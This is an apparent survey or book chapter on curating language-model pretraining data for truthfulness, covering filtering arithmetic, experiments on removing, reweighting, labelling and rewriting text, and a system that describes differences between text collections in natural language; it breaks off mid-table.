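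Judgements of single articles are therefore more useful to curators than the site ratings built from them. Llama's factuality judgements agreed well with the majority view of three human annotators (correlation 0.89). But each judgement needs a web search and a large model. For FineWeb-Edu, developers used a model of that size on only 460,000 pages and a small one on the rest. A small model trained on judgements of truth would have no access to evidence, so its scores would probably depend on style and subject instead.

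### Six hard cases

A retracted paper keeps its formal style and its place in a respected journal. A filter for Wikipedia-like text would probably favour it, and the journal's website would have a good rating. An educational filter might reject it, but only for being too technical for schoolchildren. Checking titles against a public list of retractions would easily catch the paper, but not the blog posts that repeat its findings.

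A fluent false article gets past filters that respond to style, as the two articles about the pandemic did. Filtering by website rating would have excluded both because their outlets had poor ratings, but it would have kept the same articles if they had appeared on a new, unrated site.

A GPT-3-style filter also marks down a clumsy but correct forum post because it is short and full of "I" and "you". Upvotes may help if enough people read the thread. A rating for the whole forum is of little use, since thousands of people with different levels of knowledge write there.

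A page that quotes a myth to refute it shares most of its vocabulary with pages that spread the myth. A program that checks sentences one at a time would flag the quotation as false. A classifier may also miss a refutation that comes late in the page, since the model behind FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, can process only 512 tokens. Bias detectors have a related problem. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an article from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, that called one of Donald Trump's claims about unemployment "absolutely nonsense". That wording is fair only if the claim is false, so a program has to check the claim before judging the bias. Website ratings handle this case better, because established fact-checking sites tend to be rated well.

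A court opinion may recount a plaintiff's allegations for several pages as plain statements. The opinion would still be an accurate record of the case if all of them were false. A program that checks claims against reference texts would usually find no evidence either way, because those texts rarely cover the alleged events. A developer who removed the opinion for its unproven claims would also lose the judge's explanation of the law.

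A science textbook from 1950 would score well for educational value even though it would say that human cells have 48 chromosomes, which biologists believed until researchers counted 46 in 1956. Checking the book against a current reference text would reveal the error, but an encyclopedia from 1950 would contain the same mistake. Much of the book's physics and chemistry is still correct, so labeling the book with its date may be better than removing it from the training data.

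### The arithmetic of screening

If false documents are rare, even a good classifier for truth would discard more true documents than false ones. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, 1% of them are false, and a classifier is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It discards 9,000 of the 10,000 false documents and 99,000 of the 990,000 true ones. These 108,000 documents are 10.8% of the corpus, and only 8.3% of them are false. Of the 892,000 that remain, 1,000 are false, or about 0.11%.

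In general, let π be the share of documents that are false, s the share of false documents that the classifier discards, and e the share of true documents that it discards. Then:

share of the corpus discarded = πs + (1 − π)e

false share of what remains = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − e)]

| False at the start | False documents discarded | True documents discarded | Corpus discarded | False among the discarded | False among the rest |
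|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 1.9% | 47.6% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 18.0% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Reducing the false alarms from 10% to 1% barely changes the accuracy of the remaining documents, but it keeps 89,100 more true ones. Whether that matters depends on how much text the developer can spare. FineWeb-Edu's developers discarded more than 90% of their tokens, so they might accept losing another tenth, but a developer working in a language with little text online might not.

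The last row describes a filter that discards true and false text at the same rate, so the false share stays the same however much it discards. A GPT-3-style filter appears to come close to this for news. If it discarded 50% of true articles and 52% of false ones, the false share would fall only from 1% to 0.96%.

A remainder of 0.11% may still be harmful, since it is about a hundred times the share of medical misinformation that damaged the models in the experiment by Alber and colleagues, although theirs was concentrated on medical topics. The false documents a classifier misses are also likely to be the ones that most resemble true ones, and the true documents it discards will often discuss the same subjects as false ones. Suppose 1,000 pages repeat a myth and 1,000 correct it, and the classifier discards 900 of the first group and 600 of the second. The remaining corrections outnumber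 the remaining repetitions by four to one, but the classifier has removed most of the text that explains why the myth is wrong.

### Who decides what is true

Somebody has to label the examples of true and false text used to train a truth classifier. One objection to curation is that this lets a developer or a rating organisation settle disputes for everyone who uses the model. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium caused most of them, and a labeller who checked their papers against the textbooks of the time would have marked them as false. In 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus behind COVID-19 was man-made in February 2021 and stopped in May. Facebook could reverse its policy quickly, but a developer who has filtered a corpus on a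 mistaken judgement may have to retrain the model.

The people who supply the labels also have political views. Gururangan and colleagues cite a survey in which readers were more likely to accept news as factual if it matched their own politics. Using a language model instead doesn't solve the problem. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite research in which such models gave left-leaning sites higher credibility ratings.

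Gururangan and colleagues answer that developers can't avoid such judgements, because nobody can collect a uniform sample of everything people write. Every selection method, even one that seems neutral, favours some writers over others. When they compared newspapers from 968 American high schools, the GPT-3-style filter gave higher scores to those from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Each effect was modest, with a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, for example, going with a one-point rise in the average score. FineWeb-Edu's classifier likewise reduced the share of pages about business, entertainment and travel.

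This reply shows that a corpus without a truth filter isn't neutral either, but not that judging truth is equally safe. A preference for formal prose can remove pages from both sides of a dispute, whereas a mistaken judgement about truth removes only one side. Developers can reduce the risk by acting only on claims with overwhelming evidence against them, such as the claim that coughing stops a heart attack, and leaving disputed claims in the corpus. Evans and colleagues set a similar limit by asking AI systems to avoid only negligent falsehoods. This rule would not have protected Marshall and Warren, because most doctors considered the cause of ulcers settled. Gururangan and colleagues ask developers to document their criteria for selecting text. Developers who also keep the pages they remove can restore them to the next corpus when the consensus changes.

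## Removing, upweighting and labelling text: what training experiments show

When a filter finds a web page claiming that coughing can stop a heart attack, the developer still has to decide what to do with the page. The fourth premise in the case for curation is that changing the corpus makes a model's answers more truthful with acceptable drawbacks, and the fifth is that this gain lasts through post-training. Researchers can test both premises by training models that differ only in how part of their training text was treated. Much of this work has measured toxic language, dangerous knowledge or general ability, and a treatment that works for one of these may not work for falsehoods.

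### Four treatments of one false page

Let x be the text of the page and p(x) the probability the model assigns to it. In ordinary pretraining, the page adds −log p(x) to the loss. Each treatment changes this term.

| Treatment | Term in the loss | What the model can learn from the page |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | None | Nothing |
| Lower its weight | −w · log p(x), with w between 0 and 1 | The same claim, but more weakly |
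| Label it | −log p(x given the label) | That such claims go with the label |
| Rewrite it as x′ | −log p(x′) | The claim together with its correction |

Deleting a page that repeats a myth also deletes whatever the page gets right, such as a list of symptoms. Giving the page a weight of one quarter has about the same effect as training on it in one of every four passes through the corpus. Developers can also keep the false page at full weight and give more weight to pages that correct it. If 1,000 pages repeat the myth and 1,000 correct it, either halving the weight of the repetitions or doubling the weight of the corrections gives the corrections a two-to-one advantage.

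A label works differently because the false text keeps its full weight. Suppose half the pages on the subject carry the label "reliable" and 10% of those state the myth, while the other half carry the label "unreliable" and 90% of those state it. A model that copies these frequencies gives the myth a probability of 0.1 after the label "reliable". With no label it averages over both kinds of page:

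0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

The label helps only if it is present when the model answers, or if later training teaches the model to answer as if the label were there.

Developers usually use another language model to rewrite text that contains a false claim. The new version might present the claim as something many people believe, with an explanation of why it is wrong. The rewriting model has to identify the claim as false, and it may add new mistakes.

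### Removing text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. For some models, they removed pages from C4 using a classifier that rates either toxicity or "quality", meaning resemblance to books, Wikipedia and a few selected websites. They then fine-tuned the models and tested them on questions from many subjects.

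| Pages removed from C4 | Text left | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| The most toxic, lenient threshold | 98% | +0.2% |
| The most toxic, strict threshold | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| The lowest quality, lenient threshold | 91% | +2.5% |
| The lowest quality, strict threshold | 46% | +0.7% |
| The highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

A quality filter that left 73% of the text raised the average score by 1.2%, while a toxicity filter that left 76% lowered it by 2.0%, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Toxicity filtering made the models worse at recognising toxic text, though it also made them write less of it. Quality filtering improved recognition but increased toxic output.

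These scores measure general ability. Many of the question sets supply a passage that contains the answer, so a model can score well by using the passage. Longpre and colleagues also did not test for popular misconceptions. Their results show that a filter can affect unrelated skills, but not whether any filter made the models more truthful.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text from the training data to keep models ignorant of biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, about 8% of the main corpus. One version of the filter removed all flagged documents. Another sent those from the last stage of training to a classifier, which restored about half of them. The classifier used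 less than 1% as much compute as training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer correctly without that knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

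Removal worked here partly because the subject has its own vocabulary, which most falsehoods lack. For example, a filter that dropped every page mentioning coughing and heart attacks would remove the corrections along with the myth. A model trained on the remaining text might learn neither the myth nor the right answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. They did not test false passages, but a model trained on data without a particular myth could presumably still repeat it from a search result.

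### Changing the weight of a source

Removing a source sets its weight to zero. Longpre and colleagues trained nine models, each without one group of sources from the Pile, and fine-tuned each model to answer questions.

| Source removed | Share of the text | All questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 27% | −4.8% | −5.9% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | −1.6% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 7% | −1.4% | +0.6% |
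| PubMed | 15% | −1.2% | −1.5% |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | +0.9% |
| Academic papers outside medicine | 13% | +0.2% | +2.2% |

Each row reports only one model, so differences of a percent or two may be chance. But removing Common Crawl clearly lowered scores more than removing the academic papers did, even on academic questions. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books cover so many subjects that they include much of the academic material. Medicine was an exception, because removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8%.

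These results suggest that shifting weight from web text to academic text has drawbacks. They don't refute the proposal by Evans and colleagues to do so to improve truthfulness, because a model trained on less web text might know less but also repeat fewer myths.

Other researchers have changed the weights of single sentences. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They used a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence was to be toxic, and compared several ways of using that estimate. In one of them, a sentence with reward R counts in proportion to

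exp(R / β)

where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic and β controls how strongly the reward matters. If β were 0.5, a sentence that was certainly harmless would have a weight of 1 and one that was certainly toxic a weight of 0.14. Another method penalises the model for giving a high probability to the tokens of a toxic sentence.

All the methods reduced toxic output considerably. Korbak and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions diverged from GPT-3's, as a rough sign of lost ability. Labelling gave a better trade-off between toxicity and divergence than any form of weighting. They mention falsehoods as one reason for the work, but they tested only toxicity, personal information and code style.

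### Labelling sentences and sources

For the labelled version, Korbak and colleagues put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, depending on whether its reward passed a threshold. They then prompted the model with the "good" marker when generating text. Its output had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents.

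Labelling sentences for truth would be harder, since a myth can read the same whether the writer is asserting it or correcting it. A label that doesn't require judging each sentence would avoid this problem.

A page's origin is such a label. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the website's name before each page for the first 90% of training. (Tianyu Gao led this work, and Leo Gao led the work on the Pile.) They left the names out for the last 10% because models trained only on pages with names did badly without them. Tested without a name, one such model scored 28.8% on a hard science test, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary model.

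The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. The model trained on labelled text averaged 56.7% across ten tests, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary model. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. These averages measure general ability, but one of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with labelling.

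The rise on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that labels make a model more truthful. With 817 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 1.7 percentage points, so a gap of 3.3 points could easily be chance. The researchers trained only one model of each kind. An ordinary model trained on 50% more tokens also reached 37.8%, as did one trained on more strictly filtered text, so any real gain may have come from better training in general.

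The labels also let a user steer the model. When the prompt began with the name of a trivia website, the model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, compared with 54.7% without a name and 53.6% with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The trivia site's name may have helped partly because the site's pages look like quiz questions. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's name made the output less toxic.

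Gao and colleagues conclude from experiments with scrambled names and with topic labels that the labels help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. The agents' names played a similar role in Joshi and colleagues' artificial dataset. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility that real models learn which sources tend to be right, in which case nobody would have to rate the sources in advance. The experiments with website names don't show whether this happens, since a model can group pages by source without trusting some groups more than others.

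### Rewriting harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared removing, rewriting and labelling text in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 to explain the subject's risks or history. The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into articles about ethics.

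The researchers gave every model the same kind of post-training, including examples of safe behaviour, and then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics problems. They then counted how often each model complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
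| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles added | 20.0% |
| The same, with labels added | About 8% |

The label was a warning marker, inserted at random points in harmful passages until it made up 5% of their length. It is mainly used during text generation, when a search procedure checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each possible continuation and drops the half where the marker is most likely.

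Rewriting apparently helped more than removal, but the later steps added examples of the behaviour that the test measured. Maini and colleagues did not run a comparable experiment on truthfulness, which would add articles that correct myths and dialogues in which a speaker declines to endorse them. A model that refuses to help with fraud may still repeat myths, such as the claim that coughing stops heart attacks.

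Rewriting can also lose facts. One original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions three victims. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture. The excerpt that Maini and colleagues print explains that lynchings were connected to racism but omits the year, the city and the number of victims. That might be a good trade for a model meant to discuss history sensitively, but it would be a loss for one meant to answer questions accurately.

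O'Brien and colleagues tried the reverse, rewriting accurate biology papers as false ones. They expected a model trained on the false versions to know even less about dangerous biology than one that had seen nothing on the subject. Mixing the false papers into the last stage of training had no clear benefit, and models fine-tuned on them often scored higher on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the models learned the subject's vocabulary from the papers, which made guessing easier, and that errors invented separately for each paper did not create a consistent false belief. The second explanation would fit Krestnikov's finding that models are more resistant to random errors than to a consistent false rule.

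### Whether a model needs to see falsehoods

EleutherAI documented troubling text in the Pile instead of removing it because it assumed that a capable model could learn from bad text what to avoid. Several of these experiments support a version of that view for toxicity and harmful requests. Models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity, and models trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than models trained on everything.

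Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the text. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity and scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
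|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, the benefit was largest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training text, and it shrank above that share. Stronger steering lowered the toxicity score to 2.6 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

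Li and colleagues explain the result by the way models store features. A model represents many features as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, so some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the entanglement is 0, a developer can change the feature without disturbing the others. If it is 1, the feature shares its direction with another one. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, simple classifiers that read toxicity from the activations were about one percentage point more accurate on average when a quarter of the text came from 4chan.

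The result shows that tests on a model straight after pretraining can rank two corpora in the wrong order, so a developer who removes false text should check the effect on the finished assistant. It also raises the possibility that including some false text would help, if the model learned from it to represent falsehood as a distinct feature.

But there are good reasons to doubt that falsehood works like toxicity. Toxic posts resemble each other in vocabulary and tone, and the ones in this experiment came from a single forum. A false birthday and a false medical claim may have nothing in common except that they are false. The classifier that Joshi and colleagues trained on a model's activations gave only weak evidence that models represent truth as a feature. The two problems also need different remedies, because a model can avoid an insult by saying almost anything else but can correct a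 myth only if it has learned the right answer. 4chan posts presumably contain many false claims, but Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the models repeated them, and left other kinds of unwanted text to future work.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a distinction that may explain why removal worked for them but not for Maini and colleagues. They suspect that filtering can prevent a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small set of documents. General tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, don't depend on precise knowledge, so a model may need examples to learn what to resist. They did not test this hypothesis on falsehoods.

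Falsehoods could fall on either side of this distinction. A made-up arrest figure from one set of Facebook posts is precise, and a model that wasn't trained on those posts is unlikely to produce the same number. Giving the popular answer instead of the correct one is a tendency, and removing one myth from the training data would not remove it.

The strongest practical argument for exposing models to myths in training is that users will ask about them. A model asked whether coughing stops a heart attack needs to recognise the claim as false. It doesn't have to learn this from pages that assert the myth, because debunking articles and labelled or rewritten pages also contain the claim. The need for exposure is therefore a reason to keep corrections, and to be careful with filters that can't distinguish them from the myth, but it is a weak reason to keep every page that repeats the myth.

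### Accurate text and familiar text

Replacing false text with accurate text can also help less than expected, at least in fine-tuning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares several ways to choose fine-tuning text for post-trained models with about 7 billion parameters. For one task, writing short biographies, the researchers took text either from Wikipedia or from the model's own earlier answers. They split it into single claims and kept either those that Wikipedia supported or those that the model appeared to treat as true.

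To estimate what the model believed, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a claim was true. They kept the number of claims per training example equal, because longer answers tend to contain a larger share of errors. The table gives results for one of the models, Mistral 7B.

| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
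| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, only claims the model believed | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Own answers, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Own answers, only claims Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Own answers, only claims the model believed | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Fine-tuning on text that matched the model's own beliefs worked best, even though that text contained more errors than text checked against Wikipedia. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to state things it hasn't learned. Supporting this, filtering by belief generally helped most with people and subjects that rarely appear in a large web corpus.

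Fine-tuning on claims from the model's own answers produced a much more accurate model when Wikipedia supported those claims than when they were chosen at random. Part of the improvement came from the model saying less. An answer contained about 19 correct claims before fine-tuning (29.6% of 63.1) and about 8 after the best treatment, and the fine-tuned model declined to answer more than a quarter of the time.

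This fine-tuning result doesn't carry over to pretraining, because a model starts pretraining with no beliefs for the text to match and first learns facts there. Filtering text by what a model believes also can't correct its mistaken beliefs. If the model believed that coughing stops a heart attack, the filter would probably keep the claim. To fix this, the developer would have to change the pretraining text or train the model on the correct answer. The experiment does suggest that accurate fine-tuning text works better when the model has already learned the facts in it, which gives curators another reason to make sure the pretraining corpus covers those facts well.

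### What survives post-training

The fifth premise requires that differences in pretraining text still matter after post-training. Longpre and colleagues found that a corpus's age has a small lasting effect. They pretrained models on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned each on newer or older examples of five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers. Even when the fine-tuning examples came from the same year as the test, performance fell by an average of 0.4 points for each year between the pretraining text and the test. A one-year gap between fine-tuning and testing lowered performance by 2.8 points. The pretraining effect was clear in models with 1.5 billion parameters but not in much smaller ones. Outdated text can cause false answers, but these tasks mostly measured how well the models handled text from a given period, not whether they stated outdated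 facts.

In the experiments by Maini and colleagues, all the models complied with few harmful requests after safety training. A little fine-tuning on mathematics problems then nearly quadrupled the compliance rate of the model pretrained on ordinary text, while the models with the full set of treatments changed little. When the researchers introduced the warning marker only in post-training, the rate after this fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the marker had also been in the pretraining text.

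The effect of removing text lasted even when O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo it. They fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been removed. The filtered models were still more resistant to gaining this knowledge than models that had learned it in pretraining and were then treated to suppress it. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the removed biology. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment does not show how a finished assistant would behave.

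Korbak and colleagues found that models trained with labels from the start of pretraining produced much less toxic text than models that saw labels only for the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. The corpus with the 4chan posts produced the more toxic model before preference tuning but the less toxic one afterwards.

The effects of pretraining text on toxicity, compliance with harmful requests and specialised knowledge can therefore persist through later training. None of these experiments changed the corpus and then measured truthfulness in a finished assistant. The post-training was also light. Maini and colleagues used about 200,000 dialogue examples plus safety data, roughly a tenth as many supervised examples as the recipe based on Olmo 3.

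The effect might not last as well for popular myths, because developers can train a model directly on the correct answers. But testing with direct questions may overstate how completely such training works, as it did for some of the models that Tian and Rizoiu retrained on the true capitals.

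## Describing the difference between two text collections in a sentence

Filtering a corpus divides it into two collections, the pages kept and the pages removed. Token counts and average scores don't show what kind of text was removed. Dodge and colleagues sorted pages removed from C4 into 50 groups by topic, but somebody usually has to read samples from such a group to learn what its pages have in common. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) automated this step in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. Their system compares two collections and returns short phrases, such as "is about sports", that fit one better than the other.

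The two collections can also come from sources other than a filter. Zhong and colleagues suggest comparing this year's posts on Twitter with last year's, which might produce the phrase "is optimistic about the pandemic". A researcher could also compare the inputs that activate one unit of a neural network with those that don't, to find out what the unit responds to.

### What makes a description good

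Call the two collections D₀ and D₁. The aim is to find a phrase s that is true more often of samples from D₁ than of samples from D₀. Zhong and colleagues call such a phrase a hypothesis and define it by a comparison between one sample from each side:

h(x₁, x₀) = 1 if people consider x₁ "more s" than x₀, and 0 otherwise

Here x₁ comes from D₁ and x₀ from D₀. In practice, "people" means a majority of the crowdworkers who judge the pair. Comparing two samples allows for phrases that are a matter of degree, such as "is longer", which nobody could judge from a single sentence.

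The quality of a phrase is its classification accuracy, the expected value of h over random pairs:

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

In slides about the work, Zhong and colleagues present this as a guessing game. A person receives a phrase and two samples, one from each collection, and uses the phrase to guess which collection each sample came from. If the phrase is "more positive" and the samples are a compliment and a complaint from reviews of research papers, the person assigns the compliment to D₁ and the complaint to D₀. A good phrase leads to mostly correct guesses.

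In principle, a researcher could find the best phrase by playing this game with every possible phrase. According to the slides, testing one phrase on 100 pairs costs about $10, and the number of possible phrases is practically unlimited. The system therefore uses one language model, the proposer, to suggest promising phrases and another, the verifier, to replace the crowdworkers.

### How the system finds five phrases

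The proposer is GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for five samples from each collection. Five random samples may be misleading because most collections overlap, and some samples from D₁ would resemble those in D₀. Zhong and colleagues therefore first trained a classifier, based on a smaller model called RoBERTa, to predict which collection each sample came from. The samples it classified most confidently are the most typical of the difference.

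They then made three pools, containing the 5% of samples with the highest confidence, the top 20%, and all of them. From each pool they drew ten random sets of samples and put each set into a prompt that ended "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". GPT-3 completed each prompt twice, which gave 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidate phrases.

Without constraints on its output, GPT-3 tended to write completions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This contains two claims, and the second describes a whole group, but the verifier can only compare individual samples. The researchers therefore blocked words such as "group" and ended each completion at the first comma or full stop.

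The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It receives a sample from each collection, labelled A and B, and answers a yes-or-no question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The system tests every candidate phrase on 400 random pairs, asks about each pair in both orders, and returns the five phrases with the highest scores. Testing 60 candidates takes 48,000 questions. Paying people to test the same candidates on only 100 pairs each would cost about $600 at the price in the slides.

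The verifier also compensates for how little text the proposer receives. A phrase that happens to fit five samples will score badly on 400 pairs if it doesn't fit the rest of the collection.

### Why the verifier answers in both orders

Suppose the verifier had a habit of answering yes. If the sample from D₁ were always sentence A, every phrase would get a nearly perfect score, however irrelevant it was. The system corrects for this by swapping the samples and subtracting the second answer from the first:

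score for a pair = ½ · (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1)

V is 1 if the verifier answers that the first sample is "more s", and 0 if it answers no. The formula has four possible results.

| Is the D₁ sample "more s"? | Is the D₀ sample "more s"? | Score for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0.5 |
| No | Yes | 0 |

A verifier that always answers yes now gives every phrase a score of 0.5. For a more useful case, suppose that 240 of the 400 pairs favour D₁, 40 favour D₀ and 120 are undecided. Each undecided pair counts half, so the phrase scores

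(240 + 60) / 400 = 0.75

A score of 0.5 means the phrase doesn't help tell the collections apart. A score of 1 means the verifier picked the D₁ sample in every pair, and a score below 0.5 means the phrase fits D₀ better. With 400 pairs, chance alone can move a score of 0.75 by about 0.03 in either direction, so small differences in rank mean little.

For a phrase that is simply true or false of each sample, the score has another interpretation. Let p₁ be the share of D₁ samples that fit the phrase and p₀ the share of D₀ samples. A pair favours D₁ if only the D₁ sample fits, which happens with probability p₁(1 − p₀). It favours D₀ with probability p₀(1 − p₁). The difference between these is p₁ − p₀, so with an error-free verifier

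expected score = ½ · (1 + p₁ − p₀)

A phrase that fits 70% of D₁ and 20% of D₀ scores 0.75. A phrase that fits 1% of D₁ and none of D₀ scores only 0.505, even though every sample it fits comes from D₁. This is a serious weakness for anyone looking for false text. For example, a myth might appear on 1% of the pages in one version of a corpus and on none in another. The phrase that names the myth would then rank below "is formal in tone" if 55% of pages in the first version and 50% in the second were formal. The proposer might not suggest the myth at all, since a random set of five pages from the first version has only a 5% chance of including it. The classifier that picks typical samples would improve those odds if it learned to recognise the myth.

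The order of texts still affects how language models compare them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models used as judges, reports that they favour the first of two responses on average and give the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the responses are swapped. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that averaging the results from both orders removes this bias, because each text appears once in each position.

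The average also doesn't show how many pairs were undecided, or why. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses model judges to compare research ideas, separately lists comparisons whose result depends on order, as ones the judge could not resolve. The score of 0.75 above came from 240 wins, 40 losses and 120 undecided pairs, but 300 wins and 100 losses would give the same score. A pair is undecided if the verifier answers no both times or yes both times. Two answers of no may be correct, for example if the phrase is "mentions a medicine" and neither sample does. Two answers of yes contradict each other, and many of them would suggest that the verifier doesn't understand the phrase.

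Swapping the samples doesn't remove biases unrelated to order. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people picked it in 60.2%. A verifier with this preference could favour the collection with longer texts in either order. But those judges were rating response quality, and UnifiedQA may behave differently.

### Training data written by GPT-3

Neither model had been built for its task, and no dataset existed to train them on. Zhong and colleagues made one by starting with phrases and then producing text to fit them.

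They thought of ten phrases, showed GPT-3 five at a time and kept any new ones it added. This produced 302 phrases. Some were superficial, such as "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence", while others concerned a topic or an opinion, such as "loves school" or "supports universal healthcare".

GPT-3 then wrote samples for each phrase. A model asked for text that fits "loves school" may write "I love school", and such samples would teach the proposer to look for shared words. The researchers therefore listed forbidden words for each phrase by hand. One sample that avoided them was "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot."

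For each phrase, the training data also needed text that doesn't fit it. For a narrow phrase such as "talks about microwaves", the researchers could use samples written for other phrases. But many random sentences fit "uses past tense", so for phrases like this they added contrasting ones, such as "uses future tense", and used samples of those instead. This brought the total to 352 phrases, and GPT-3 wrote 15 samples for each. Three crowdworkers voted on whether each sample fit its phrase, and the majority decided. If fewer than five samples passed for a phrase, the researchers wrote more.

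The researchers trained the proposer to produce a phrase from five samples that fitted it and five that did not. They used only two passes and a low learning rate so that it would not memorise the 302 phrases. They trained the verifier on 30 pairs for each phrase, with yes as the correct answer in one order and no in the other. They then averaged the verifier's new parameters with the original ones, which tends to improve a model's performance on material unlike its training examples.

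An appendix to the paper connects the proposer and the verifier through Bayes' rule. Let X₁ to Xₖ be samples and Y₁ to Yₖ the collections they came from. Then

p(h | X, Y) ∝ p(h) · ∏ p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ, h)

A phrase becomes more probable with every sample whose collection it predicts correctly. The verifier estimates the terms in the product, one comparison at a time. The proposer estimates the left side directly by guessing a probable phrase from a few samples. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models for the different parts of the formula could generate training data for each other without human labels, but they did not try this.

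### Results on 54 tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on pairs of collections whose difference was already known. They took the pairs from 54 existing text classification datasets, each of which divides texts into two classes, such as spam and non-spam messages. People had already written one or more descriptions of the positive class in each dataset. The system received the positive class as D₁ and the negative class as D₀, and the researchers compared its five phrases with the human descriptions.

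The researchers first tried BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. It ranked the versions of the system in the expected order, but the average scores all fell between 0.899 and 0.930, which made the differences hard to interpret. They then rated 1,350 phrases by hand without knowing which version had produced them.

| Rating | Human description | System's phrase |
|---|---|---|
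| Same meaning | "is against feminism" | "is a criticism of feminism" |
| Close | "is about math or science" | "is about science" |
| Correlated but different | "describes a situation where people need shelter" | "is about earthquake" |
| Unrelated | "asks about an entity" | "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'" |

For each task they counted the best rating among the five phrases. The headline figures combine the top two ratings.

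| Version of the system | Same meaning | Close | Correlated | Unrelated | Same or close |
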